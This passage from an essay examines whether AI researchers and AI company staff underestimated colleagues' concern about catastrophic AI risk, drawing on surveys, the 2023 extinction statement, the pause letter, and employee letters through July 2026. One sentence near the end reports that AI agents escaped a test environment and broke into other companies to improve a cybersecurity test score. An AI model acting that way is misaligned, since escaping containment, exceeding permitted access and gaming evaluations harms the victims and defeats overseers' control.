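| NLP research will have a positive impact on the world in future | 71% | 87% |
| Governments should regulate NLP systems | 35% | 41% |

If researchers had generally thought their colleagues were unworried, the average guess about catastrophe would have been far below 36%. Respondents also knew the field was split over whether AGI should be a priority, and Michael and colleagues call AGI a "known controversy".

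The survey found several large mistakes in respondents' predictions. The biggest was about scaling, the idea that existing methods will solve the field's problems given enough data and computing power. Respondents thought nearly half of their colleagues believed this, but only about one in six did. Michael and colleagues suggest that public discussion of ever-larger models did not reflect what most of the field thought. Conspicuous liberals at Vassar had misled their fellow students in much the same way.

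According to the post *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk*, machine-learning researchers' public discussion of AGI seemed "wildly out of step" in its seriousness with surveys in which half of them gave at least a 10% chance of existential catastrophe. Anyone who judged the field by that discussion would have underestimated its concern about catastrophe. The NLP researchers did not, at least on average, so they probably had better information about their colleagues than public discussion provided. A commenter on the post doubted that the survey probabilities were considered beliefs. If they weren't, there was less hidden concern to underestimate.

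The statement about making AGI a priority is a poor measure of concern, since someone excited by AGI's benefits could also agree with it. The catastrophe statement is better, but respondents read it in different ways. "Plausible" can mean possible or fairly likely. Some respondents found the idea ridiculous because nobody would give an AI system the "big red button", while others thought that a mistake by an AI system with a minor advisory role could cause a catastrophe in a tense crisis. Others said they would have agreed if the comparison had been less extreme than nuclear war. These ambiguities make the 36% hard to interpret, but they also affected the guesses, so comparing the two still makes sense.

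Since 36% is a minority, only the looser version of the claim could apply to this group. The survey found worried researchers, as that version requires, but it did not find that researchers underestimated how many of their colleagues were worried.

### What the averages could hide

People who are unsure tend to guess near the middle. The average guesses for the survey's statements all fell between 35% and 73%, although actual agreement ranged from 17% to 89%. The accurate guesses in the first two rows of the table are therefore weak evidence that researchers understood their colleagues, because a respondent who had no idea and ticked 40–60% would have been right both times. The same tendency may explain why respondents underestimated how many colleagues expected a change as large as the Industrial Revolution.

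The catastrophe result is harder to dismiss this way because the average guess, 37%, is well below the middle. Only three of the 32 statements had a lower average guess, and only three had less actual agreement. Respondents knew this was one of the less popular views in the survey.

There could still be some underestimation behind the average. Suppose half of the respondents had no idea and ticked the middle band. For the overall average to be 37%, the other half must have guessed 24% on average. That is 12 points too low, a much smaller error than the 30-point one about scaling. But because the bands are wide, the average would have been only 30% if every respondent had known the true figure and ticked 20–40%. By that standard, respondents slightly overestimated their colleagues' concern.

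Individual guesses were much less accurate than the averages. In the 2022 report, Michael and colleagues found that respondents who were "completely confident" in their guesses missed by an average of 20.9 percentage points across the survey. Those who were slightly confident did best, but still missed by 18.5 points. On government regulation, the average guess was only 6 points too low, yet 31% of respondents chose the lowest band.

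Something similar could have happened with the catastrophe question. If 55% of respondents had ticked 0–20% and the other 45% had ticked 60–80%, the average would also have been 37%. Most respondents would then have badly underestimated their colleagues' concern, and the rest would have overestimated it just as badly. Miller's definition excludes this case because it requires the errors to run in the same direction. But a worried researcher who wrongly thinks she is almost alone may keep quiet even if some of her colleagues overestimate how common her concern is.

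For link 3, the worried researchers' guesses matter most, because these are the people who might have spoken. The average combines their guesses with everyone else's, but the worried respondents probably guessed higher than the unworried ones because of the false consensus effect. If the unworried respondents guessed 32% on average, for example, the worried ones must have guessed about 46% to produce the overall average of 37%. They would then have overestimated how many colleagues agreed with them. The worried respondents could have guessed too low on average only if they guessed lower than the unworried ones, which would reverse the usual pattern.

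### Who took part, and when

Respondents were predicting the answers of all active authors in the field, but the "actual" figures come only from the 327 people who took part, who were not a random sample. Of these, 73% worked in academia. Americans made up 58% of respondents, compared with 35% of ACL members, and 3% of respondents lived in China, compared with 9% of members. About three-quarters of respondents followed NLP discussions on Twitter, and 37% had heard about the survey there.

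If respondents were more worried than the rest of the field, the true share was below 36% and they overestimated it; if they were less worried, they underestimated it. Twitter users may also guess unusually well or badly. They see more of their colleagues' opinions than other researchers do, but those opinions come disproportionately from frequent posters, and only 18% of respondents posted routinely.

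Only 72 respondents worked in industry. The target group excluded staff at frontier AI companies who don't publish at NLP conferences, so the survey can't show whether they misjudged one another's views.

The survey took place about six months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so its results may not describe what researchers have believed since. But the timing was good for testing the claim about silence before 2023, because respondents made their guesses before the public statement that supposedly corrected them.

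A researcher who correctly judges opinion across the field can still misjudge the people she works with. A PhD student might know that a third of NLP researchers share her worry but wrongly assume that her supervisor would laugh at it, much as the postdoc in the Asilomar anecdote misjudged his professor. Beliefs about close colleagues may have the most influence on whether researchers speak up, but Michael and colleagues asked only about the field as a whole.

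### Silence without a mistake

The respondents did not say whether they had discussed catastrophic risk in public or felt free to. The 36% who found an AI catastrophe plausible were in the minority, and many of them probably knew it. According to spiral of silence theory, that alone could have kept them quiet. If they already estimated their colleagues' concern correctly, a signature list could not have corrected their estimate, though it could have made speaking safer.

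The survey could also have helped by creating common knowledge. Each researcher might have known that about a third of her colleagues found a catastrophe plausible, but thought that her colleagues believed only 5% did. She would then expect them to treat her as a crank. To detect this, the team would have had to ask respondents what they thought *other people's* guesses would be. Michael and colleagues did not ask this, but they saw the value of publicity and wrote that, thanks to the survey, "we can know that we know" that AGI is controversial.

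So the survey is evidence that researchers were not making the mistake described in link 2, at least in NLP in 2022. There are other ways a public statement could have made people more willing to speak, and the survey does not rule them all out.

### Predictions about digital minds and other subjects

A newer study of AI experts did find a large error, on a different question. For *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 people in February and March 2025, including 18 experts in AI research and policy, about digital minds, meaning computer systems capable of subjective experience. Participants gave their own forecasts and predicted the median forecast of the other experts in their group, and accurate predictions counted towards their pay.

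The AI experts gave a median probability of 50% that digital minds would exist by 2040. On average, they had predicted that the median would be 32%. A gap that large would be unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.01). The 18 specialists in digital minds also guessed too low, predicting 42% when their median was 50.5%, but that difference could have been chance. Philosophers and other academic specialists were almost exactly right. The seven professional forecasters guessed too high, predicting 30.4% when their median was 15%.

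The AI experts' error looks like pluralistic ignorance about an idea many people find strange. Caviola and Saad suggest that professional pressure may discourage people from saying they expect digital minds soon, which would make the view seem rarer than it is. But they recruited participants partly through research groups and networks interested in the subject, so their sample probably had a higher share of believers than AI research as a whole. They also mention that participants may have judged their profession correctly but failed to allow for who would take such a survey. With only 18 AI experts, it is hard to tell which explanation is right.

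The same experts predicted their group's answers more accurately on a second question, about what share of the public would believe in digital minds ten years after the first one existed. They predicted that the group's median answer would be 53.9%, and it was 57.5%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This question is a weaker parallel to AI risk, because predicting that the public will come to believe something odd is less embarrassing than believing it yourself.

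People can also overestimate how much their peers prioritize AI risk. *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* reports that effective altruists expected their community to rank AI risk and other existential risks as the most promising causes to work on, whereas members tended to rate global health and animal welfare as more promising. Most effective altruists are not AI researchers, but their mistake seems to resemble the one about scaling, where people also overestimated support for a prominent view.

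A commenter on the post *Existential risk from AI survey results* had taken an earlier survey and given a probability of 65% to outcomes that they expected respected effective altruists to put at only 10%. They "felt a bit odd" about this and worried about making themselves or their community look weird, but they gave their real numbers anyway, in what they believed was an anonymous survey. This is only one person's account, but it suggests that some people who feel outnumbered might adjust their answers even in private.

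No later survey seems to have asked AI researchers to predict their colleagues' views on catastrophe. In June 2026, Brazilek, Tidmarsh and Woodward ran online polls for *Community Polls on Alignment Controversies* because people they had talked to had "very different intuitions" about where the alignment community stood on disputed questions. But they asked respondents for their own opinions, not for predictions of others' answers. Without a second round of predictions, we cannot tell whether researchers' guesses about one another's views changed after the public statement of 2023.

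## The 2023 statement on extinction risk and the letters around it

In May 2023, Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, claimed that even people in the AI community underestimated how many of their colleagues were worried. His organisation had just published a statement, a single sentence of 22 words, meant partly to correct this. Its signers called "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" a global priority, alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war.

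### How the statement came about

The idea for the statement came from David Krueger, a machine-learning professor then at the University of Cambridge. He later told Canadian parliamentarians that he had "initiated" it. The Center for AI Safety credits him with proposing one sentence instead of a longer letter, so that more people could agree on it.

Krueger was already worried when he entered the field, and hoped to learn that the experts had good reasons not to be. Instead, he told the parliamentarians, he found that "nobody was really thinking about it". He also said that extinction had been a taboo topic for most of his career, and that researchers feared losing their jobs if they talked about it. These statements probably describe different researchers or different years, since people who have never thought about a danger have no worry to hide. He said that more of his colleagues became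 concerned over time, but he did not say that they had misjudged one another. His account fits a mixture of inattention and justified fear at least as well as it fits pluralistic ignorance.

According to Roose's *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* (2023), the organisers first showed the sentence to a few eminent experts, including Geoffrey Hinton, who had just left Google and no longer risked offending an employer. The text then reached several of the major AI companies, where some employees signed it. More than 350 people had signed by the time the Center for AI Safety published it on 30 May, so nobody had to be the first to sign publicly. According to the Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the organisers verified signers by email or personal contact. This guards against forged names but doesn't measure how strongly anyone held the view.

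In a preamble longer than the statement, the organisers wrote that it can be "difficult to voice concerns" about the most severe risks. They wanted to overcome this obstacle and to "create common knowledge of the growing number" of experts and public figures who took those risks seriously. The phrase "growing number" suggests that people had recently changed their minds, as Hinton and Yoshua Bengio had, and the number could have grown without a large group having hidden its views for years.

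Hendrycks gave a different reason to the Australian broadcaster ABC, saying the public "deserves to know what the stakes are" (Vincent, *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI*). A statement could inform the public without teaching researchers anything about one another. One signer, Connor Leahy of the AI company Conjecture, told Vincent the statement showed it was "common knowledge" that the threats were real. He seems to have meant that people working on AI generally accepted this, but a few hundred signatures can't establish that.

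### Who signed

Hinton and Bengio headed the list of signers, which also included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, as well as Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the standard AI textbook. Yann LeCun, who had shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign, and neither did the leaders of his employer, Meta. LeCun had signed the 2015 open letter, which never mentioned extinction. People who had signed that letter therefore split over the 2023 statement, and signing the statement was much better evidence of concern than signing the letter had been.

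A copy of the Center for AI Safety's list from the day after publication includes at least 31 people from Google DeepMind, 16 from OpenAI and 10 from Anthropic. Four of these also worked at universities. These employees ranged from founders to ordinary members of technical staff. The junior names may have been the most useful to a worried employee at one of these companies, since she could compare herself with them more easily than with a chief executive.

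AI researchers would have learned little about their field from some of the other signatures. Dozens came from physicists, philosophers and other outsiders, including the singer Grimes. Russell and David McAllester had made their concern public years earlier. Eric Horvitz's signature was more informative, because commentators in 2015 had contrasted the Microsoft researcher's calm with the worry of Bill Gates, who also signed. Another signatory, Bart Selman, remembered the mood of the 2008–09 Asilomar panel as "it's not going to happen".

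By October 2024, the few Meta employees on the Center for AI Safety's list included a research scientist and a director of marketing science, whom the center classed as an "AI Scientist". Employees may have found it easier to sign at companies whose leaders had signed. But worried people may also prefer to work for leaders who share their worry, and the organisers may have had better contacts at some companies than others.

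### The "handful of doomers"

Hendrycks told Roose that the statement was a "coming-out" for some industry leaders who had voiced their concerns only in private. He said that people, even within the AI community, often wrongly believed there were only "a handful of doomers", when many people would express concerns privately.

This is close to a textbook claim of pluralistic ignorance, but Hendrycks offered no survey or other data to support it, at least in the interview. His organisation was asking people to sign, so he was well placed to hear about private worries. Those conversations are some evidence that researchers were concerned, but much weaker evidence of what most researchers believed about their colleagues, which is what they had supposedly got wrong.

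The best measurement from the time is evidence against Hendrycks's claim. A year earlier, the survey of language-AI researchers had found that 36% considered an AI catastrophe plausible, and that respondents' average guess at that share was 37%, far more than a handful. He could still have been right about some groups, such as staff at frontier AI companies, few of whom took the survey.

He also switched from "doomers" to people with "concerns". "Doomer" usually means someone who thinks disaster is likely, but a person who gives it a 5% chance may well be concerned. A researcher could correctly believe that the field contained few doomers but many people with some concern.

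Some of the signatories had already made their concerns public. Hinton had done so when he left Google, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had told a Senate hearing in May that if the technology went wrong, "it can go quite wrong". Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023), in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, wrote that extinction risk had gone mainstream that year, citing mentions by Downing Street and in a White House strategy document. A researcher who followed the news would have learned little from the most famous names on the list beyond their willingness to appear together.

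### The letter that asked for a pause

Two months earlier, the Future of Life Institute had published a letter urging AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Its signers' concerns included propaganda, the automation of jobs and the loss of control over civilisation. The companies did not pause, although more than 1,000 technologists and researchers soon signed and tens of thousands of other people followed. Roose notes that few of the early signers came from the leading AI companies.

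Employees who signed the March letter were publicly asking their employers to stop an important part of their business, while those who signed the May statement were agreeing with a sentence that their chief executives had also signed. This difference in risk could explain why company staff were much more visible on the May list, even if none of them had changed their minds about AI or about their colleagues.

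Hendrycks told Roose that the organisers kept the statement short to unite experts who disagreed about the exact dangers or the remedies. They did not want "a very large menu of 30 potential interventions", because that would have diluted the message. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) points out that the resulting sentence left open what the risks were, how severe the signers thought they were, how to reduce them and who should do it.

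Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1% and someone who puts it at 50% could both sign the May statement. One might want to shut down the largest AI projects while the other runs one. This vagueness does little harm to the statement as a test of whether researchers were concerned, since both signers think extinction plausible enough to deserve serious attention. It matters more to someone deciding whether to speak, because a researcher who wants a pause can't tell from the list how many signers would support her if she said so.

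### What the pause letter's signers believed

People who sign a letter may not agree with its demand, even when the demand is precise. In the spring of 2023, two MIT students, Struckman and Kupiec, asked early signers of the March letter why they had signed. They contacted 143 people, mostly the first signers with public email addresses, received 37 contributions, and spoke to 21 of the contributors (*Why They're Worried*, 2023).

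Almost none had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed, and some doubted it was the right step. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line" of the letter. Ricardo Baeza-Yates, a research director at Northeastern University, thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong. One anonymous signer had not read the whole letter.

Most signatories did not expect the apocalyptic outcome that parts of the letter warned about. They were more worried about misinformation, fraud, unemployment, weapons, or a few companies gaining too much power. Some did fear extinction, including James Koppel, a software researcher who argued that nobody should pursue powerful AI if it had even a 1% chance of wiping out humanity. Anyone who read every signature as agreement with Koppel would have greatly overestimated how common his view was.

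The signers mainly wanted to slow the race between companies and to get the attention of developers, regulators and the public. Struckman and Kupiec do not list reassuring worried colleagues among the signers' main motives. Peter Reiner, a professor who studies the ethics of neuroscience, came closest to that motive when he hoped the letter gave companies "some cover" for being cautious. Benjamin Kuipers, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, doubted that companies would pause, partly because none could trust its rivals to do the same. That lack of trust would remain a problem even if everyone knew how worried everyone else was.

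The interviews come from a student course paper, and only about a quarter of those contacted contributed. Signers with reservations may have been especially eager to explain themselves. Still, the paper shows that at least some prominent experts will sign a text they largely reject if they think it will draw attention to a problem.

At least three of the interviewees also signed the May statement: Andrew Barto, a pioneer of reinforcement learning; Phillip Isola, a computer-vision researcher at MIT; and the philosopher Steve Petersen. Three weeks before the statement came out, Isola told Struckman that he was "most worried about the weaponization of this technology". That is consistent with signing, but a colleague who saw only his signature might have assumed that he feared extinction most.

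### Commercial motives

Critics attacked the May statement as soon as it appeared. Salon's *Is AI really a threat on par with nuclear war?* (2023) reports a backlash against signers who were building the products the statement warned about, such as Altman and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis. In Popular Science's *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same*, Dylan Baker of the Distributed AI Research Institute called it "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm". The media theorist Douglas Rushkoff compared the executives to people who shout "hold me back!" before a fight they don't intend to start.

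Companies could benefit from such a warning. A product that might end the world sounds powerful, which helps attract investors. Talk of distant disasters can draw regulators' attention away from present harms, such as biased systems and badly paid workers. Rules against catastrophe can also be easier for large companies to follow than for small ones, and Altman had said he supported licences for makers of the largest models. VentureBeat's *AI pioneers Hinton, Ng, LeCun, Bengio amp up x-risk debate* reports that LeCun and Andrew Ng, another prominent researcher, later accused big technology companies of using fear of extinction to consolidate their power.

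Altman's behaviour gave the critics some support. DW reports that while calling for regulation, he had threatened to withdraw OpenAI from Europe over the EU's planned AI law, then partly retracted the threat. Signing the May statement did not show whether he was sincere, because it committed him to nothing. An executive who wanted only publicity could also have signed it without harming their company.

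But commercial motives poorly explain the rest of the list. Hinton had quit his job at Google, and the signers included more than 100 professors of AI, many of whom had no company to promote. Krueger, who started the project, was an academic. Critics could point to a different interest, since the Center for AI Safety received more than 90% of its funding from Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker linked to effective altruism, according to VentureBeat's *Top AI researcher dismisses AI extinction fears, challenges hero scientist narrative*. Open Philanthropy's main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, and its co-chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, both signed the statement. But they would presumably fund work on extinction risk if they sincerely believed in it, so the money is weak evidence of an ulterior motive.

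Hendrycks replied to the complaint about present harms that it would be reckless either to ignore them or to attend only to them. That doesn't fully answer Lazar and colleagues, who argued that history shows the greatest risks come from the people who control a technology. On their view, the statement was misdirected even if its signers were sincere, because some of the people who control AI were at the top of the list of signers.

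Insincere signatures would overstate how many people in the industry were worried, but they could still lead people to talk about the risk. An OpenAI employee who saw Altman's name would have learned that she could probably mention extinction at work without losing her job, whatever Altman privately believed.

### Two silent majorities

Some sceptics thought the public had the wrong idea of the field for the opposite reason. They believed a few famous people were voicing alarm while most researchers quietly disagreed. The newsletter column *Existential risk I don't get it* cites the Stanford computer scientist Chris Manning on the "large, quiet majority" in AI. Later in 2023, LeCun called on the "silent majority" of AI scientists and engineers to speak up, as VentureBeat's *AI pioneers Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio clash* reports.

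LeCun defined his majority loosely, as people who either did not believe in extinction scenarios or believed that humans could make AI safe, and who thought open-source AI was the best way to do so. Someone who feared extinction could therefore qualify if they thought open development would prevent it. Bengio replied that humans could make AI safe but were investing 50 to 100 times more in making it capable than in safety and governance. His main disagreement on remedies was about open source, which he compared to letting everyone own a machine gun. The critics' point about commercial motives also applies here, since Meta was giving away its own models.

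Neither LeCun nor Hendrycks gave a count, but the AI Impacts survey from October 2023 suggests how both could believe that most of the field agreed with them. Of its respondents, 58% gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, so Hendrycks could say that most had concerns. But 62% gave it less than 10%, so LeCun could say that most did not believe in such scenarios. Both sides could count the roughly one-fifth of respondents who gave answers from 5% up to just under 10%, since they didn't expect a catastrophe but didn't rule it out.

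Kyunghyun Cho, a New York University professor who had studied under Bengio, made a related criticism in his interview with VentureBeat. He objected to a "hero scientist" narrative that credits a few individuals with the work of thousands, and thought there was a reason the organisers of such letters "always put Geoff and Yoshua at the top". Readers may give two famous names more weight than hundreds of others and so get a distorted picture of the field. Cho also said the effective altruists who warned of AI doom were loud but "a fringe group" in machine learning. That could be true even if many researchers outside the movement were worried.

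Cho said he generally avoided telling people what he thought of AI risk because he was only one individual and did not consider himself a reliable guide to such uncertain questions. He had also never signed a petition of this kind. Worried researchers could keep quiet out of the same modesty rather than fear of their colleagues, and learning that those colleagues agreed with them would not necessarily persuade them to speak.

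He also pointed out that sceptics had nothing sensible to sign, since it would be ridiculous to write a letter declaring that there was "absolutely no way" a rogue AI could destroy humanity. Someone who thinks extinction is possible can sign a short, cautious sentence, but someone who thinks it very unlikely would have to claim more certainty than a careful scientist wants to. The lack of an equally famous sceptical statement is therefore poor evidence that sceptics were rare.

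The May statement may have affected some sceptics by giving the idea of extinction risk more authority. The column that cites Manning compares fears about AI to old panics over novels and elevators, but the columnist felt obliged to keep an open mind because respected scientists took the risk seriously. If such a reader became more worried, the statement would have persuaded them, even if they had already estimated correctly how many researchers were worried.

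### The 2025 call for a prohibition

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published a *Statement on Superintelligence*, meaning AI far more capable than humans. Its signers combined the brevity of the May statement with a much stronger demand than the March letter's. They called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, to remain until there was "broad scientific consensus" that people could build it safely and controllably, along with "strong public buy-in". No leaders of AI companies had signed as of that month, according to *What open letters have been written about AI safety?*

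The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all signed the 2023 statement, so their absence from this one is weak evidence that they had stopped worrying. They could still think extinction possible but reject a ban, perhaps because they trusted their own companies to be careful or expected foreign rivals to ignore one. Employees faced a harder choice than in 2023, because signing now meant calling for a ban on a technology their employers might be trying to build.

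The demand for public support also gave people who did not fear extinction a reason to sign. Someone could believe that superintelligence would be safe and still think that a few companies had no right to impose it on everyone else.

| Text | What signers asked for | Leaders of the top AI companies | Why a worried researcher might refuse | Why an unworried researcher might sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
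| Pause letter, March 2023 | A pause of at least six months on the largest models | Few signatures from their companies | Thinks a pause would fail or help less careful rivals | Wants attention for misinformation or job losses |
| *Statement on AI Risk*, May 2023 | Global priority for reducing extinction risk | Heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed | Distrusts the organisers or dislikes petitions | Wants to please an employer or appear responsible |
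| *Statement on Superintelligence*, October 2025 | A ban until there is scientific consensus and public support | None had signed that month | Thinks a ban would be unworkable or go too far | Thinks the public should decide |

Of the three texts, the May 2023 statement comes closest to measuring concern directly. Signing either of the others also meant taking a position on policy, so fewer signatures from company employees in 2025 would not show that private worry had declined. Such a drop could just mean that fewer employees supported a ban or were willing to ask for one in public.

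## Statements by AI company employees, 2024 to July 2026

An employee of an AI company may have good reason to keep quiet even if she knows what her colleagues think, because her employer controls her salary, her shares and her access to the work. If that is why insiders stayed silent, they should speak more readily when they risk less by speaking, whether or not they learn anything new about each other's views. Between 2024 and July 2026, employees signed three letters that exposed them to very different risks.

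### The "Right to Warn" letter

In *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Jacob Hilton, Daniel Kokotajlo and eleven other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind listed risks that ranged from deeper inequality to a loss of control "potentially resulting in human extinction". They said that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing their concerns to anyone except the companies themselves, and that some of them feared retaliation. Ordinary whistleblower law gave them little protection because it focuses on illegal activity, and many of the risks were not yet regulated. They asked AI companies to promise four things:

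- not to ban criticism about risks, or punish it by interfering with money that employees had already earned;
- to give staff an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation;
- to let staff raise concerns in public too, provided they protected trade secrets;
- not to retaliate against anyone who published confidential information about risks after other channels had failed.

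Six of the eight former employees who signed the letter gave their names. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only one of the five current employees to do so, and the other four, all at OpenAI, signed anonymously. Fear of their employers would explain this pattern, but thirteen people are too few to show how common that fear was, and people who expect retaliation are the most likely to sign a letter about it.

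Their fear was based on an agreement that OpenAI asked departing staff to sign, which Kelsey Piper had reported on for Vox eighteen days earlier. Willison (2024) quotes Piper as writing that it forbade them, for the rest of their lives, from criticising the company or even acknowledging that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign or broke the terms could lose all their vested equity (shares already earned), which was probably worth millions of dollars.

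The agreement partly explains silence without pluralistic ignorance, but it could also have caused pluralistic ignorance. An employee who saw a colleague leave without criticizing the company could not tell whether the colleague was content or bound by the agreement, and the colleague was not allowed to explain. If employees assumed that silent colleagues were content, they would have underestimated how many of those who left were worried.

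OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity. But a threat can keep people quiet even if nobody carries it out. *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes a statement in which Altman also said he had not known about the provision and was "genuinely embarrassed". Piper's follow-up report included documents with Altman's signature that gave the company broad power over employees' equity. NBC Los Angeles quotes a memo in which the company acknowledged that departing employees may have been told they had to sign to keep their shares.

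According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024), OpenAI sent a memo on 23 May 2024 releasing most former employees from their promises not to disparage the company, except where it had made the same promise to them. A former Anthropic employee also reported on *Habryka’s Shortform Feed*, an online discussion page, that Anthropic had released them from a "concealed non-disparagement" agreement.

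The exit agreements can't explain all of the silence, because they restricted criticism of a company, not discussion of AI's dangers in general. At least 16 OpenAI employees had signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk while the agreements were still in use. The agreements applied only to people who had left, so the four current employees who hid their names must have feared something else, such as losing their jobs.

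Some readers thought the signers had little to reveal. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* notes that Kokotajlo made just one specific complaint in an accompanying news article, that Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 without proper testing, and Microsoft denied it. Platformer suggests that the signers' agreements may have barred them from saying more, but an outsider could not tell whether they had more to say. Kristian Hammond, a computer scientist at Northwestern University, thought that by concentrating on legal protection, the signers had missed the larger conversation about AI's effects on society.

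### Backing a bill that employers opposed

In September 2024, AI company employees publicly disagreed with their employers about SB 1047, which California's legislature had passed. The bill set safety rules for powerful AI models and protected employees who spoke up about risks. Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024) reports that around 120 current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed a statement supporting it. They wrote that the most powerful models "may soon pose severe risks", such as making biological weapons easier to obtain. Such risks need not threaten human survival, so a signature was only a rough sign of concern about extinction.

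Tech.co's *AI Workers Rebel Against Employers to Back Safety Bill* reports 113 signers and cites a San Francisco Standard count of 37 who worked for companies that opposed the bill: 19 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and three at Meta. Some signed anonymously. Fortune (2024) reports that OpenAI urged Governor Gavin Newsom not to sign the bill. Newsom vetoed it at the end of the month.

More OpenAI employees opposed their company's position on the bill in September than had signed the June letter, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that none of them dared to speak. Speaking had probably become less risky, because OpenAI had abandoned its exit terms, more people were signing together, and supporting a bill is milder than accusing AI companies of avoiding oversight. But 37 people were still a tiny fraction of the staff at three large companies.

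### Should safety staff speak out?

A year later, Ishual and Bagiński (2025), in the LessWrong post *Safety researchers should take a public stance*, addressed safety staff who privately thought the race between AI companies was unacceptably dangerous. They urged these employees to say publicly that they would prefer a ban on AGI, even if they kept their jobs. They argued that keeping such views private "hinders the development of common knowledge". They compared the situation to a stag hunt, a game in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all take part, so each settles for a rabbit unless they expect the others to join.

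Samuel Buteau, who writes as Ishual, wrote a dialogue modelled on many private conversations with friends. The friend in the dialogue refuses to call publicly for an international agreement to stop the AI race because they fear that colleagues would "react very poorly" and that they would lose face, and perhaps their job. This is some of the clearest testimony that employees feared their colleagues as well as their employers, but it doesn't show whether the colleagues would have reacted that way.

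Another LessWrong commenter came much closer to describing pluralistic ignorance, writing that employees lacked common knowledge of how many people inside the companies thought the goal was the wrong one. The commenter thought this explained why generally only former employees had spoken out, although dozens of current employees had backed SB 1047. The commenter also blamed the companies' need for investment, and favoured conditional pledges like those described earlier. The comment gave no evidence of what employees believed about one another.

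Nanda, the only current employee who had signed the 2024 letter by name, disagreed with the post. Nanda did not think a ban was politically realistic and thought there were better policies to promote. Nanda expected that a public call for a ban would probably go unnoticed or, if colleagues noticed, reduce Nanda's influence at the company. Nanda worried less about being fired than about senior managers coming to see safety researchers as "radical troublemakers", which would make it harder to persuade the managers to adopt safer methods. Nanda was more optimistic about arguing the case in internal memos and discussion channels.

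This is the strategic silence that the first section distinguished from misjudging colleagues. Nanda also gave a simpler explanation, that many safety employees "genuinely disagree" with calls to shut everything down. Nanda would therefore have been "pretty shocked" if more than 50 of the thousands of people at the companies had joined such a call. An OpenAI employee in the same discussion said they took the danger of superintelligence seriously but thought it very unlikely to kill or disempower humanity within a few decades. They were happy to speed up AI development and opposed a pause.

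Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute accepted that finding 50 people might be hard, but thought that even 12 respected people inside one company could change what their colleagues felt able to discuss. Soares also said that elected officials had noticed the absence of such statements and wondered why insiders didn't speak up if they believed that everyone should stop.

An employee working on AI capabilities at Anthropic reported little social penalty for regularly telling colleagues that the world's approach to AI was reckless, but did not expect the same to be true elsewhere. A former employee of OpenAI and DeepMind recalled a "vague miasma of fear" about speaking publicly, though in hindsight there was often nothing concrete to be afraid of. This person thought most people were reacting to what they thought everyone else was reacting to. That resembles pluralistic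 ignorance about the penalty for speaking, which could exist even if people judged their colleagues' opinions of AI correctly.

The Anthropic employee also said they would probably quit if they thought that large fractions of the staff at other companies felt the same way and that those companies would not race on regardless. So at least one employee's decision to stay depended heavily on a belief about the views of staff at rival companies, whom employees know much less well than their own colleagues.

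### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026, more than a thousand AI company employees published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier*. They wrote that the leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, which might accelerate progress "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". They also wrote that competition discourages any one company or country from slowing down alone, and that the world lacks the tools to slow everyone down together. They therefore asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" needed to pace automated AI development.

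Stan (2026) points out in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* that the staff did not ask anyone to slow down yet. They also did not say what the tools would be, how fast would be too fast or who would decide. They asked nothing of their employers, unlike the signers of the 2024 letter, and did not mention extinction.

Only employees signed the statement, and it names no organising group. Altman told reporters that OpenAI, some of whose employees signed, had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

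John Schulman, the chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, headed the list of signers. His stated reason, which comes from the theory of collective action, was that the statement "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms". The organisers of the 2023 statement had wanted people to know how many experts feared the worst risks, while Schulman wanted them to know that insiders saw a possible need to coordinate. Someone could accept that possible need without thinking that AI could plausibly cause human extinction.

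Most of the other prominent signers gave different reasons. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". Matthew Rahtz of Google called the recent pace of progress a shock, even after three years of evaluating what AI systems could do. Geoff Penington of OpenAI said he used to wish it were easier to find big improvements in training, and now half wished it were harder. Rahtz and Penington were describing changes in their own views rather than a discovery that colleagues agreed with them.

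Many employees could have signed the statement because recent events had made them more worried, or because their companies had already said much the same thing. A week before the statement, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into at least two other companies, including Hugging Face, to get a better score on a cybersecurity test. In June, Anthropic had called for a globally coordinated way to pause development and disclosed that its model Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's code.

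### How many employees signed

Of the 1,134 people on akrolsmir's first-day copy of the list, 867 gave their names. The 1,134 included 533 Anthropic employees (47%), 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. The named Anthropic signers include Jacob Coxon, who resigned in September. A later version of the website lists 1,171 people, and Zvi Mowshowitz counted 1,224 the day after publication.

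Andrew Trask estimated what share of each company's staff had signed by the evening of 28 July, in figures that Mowshowitz reproduces:

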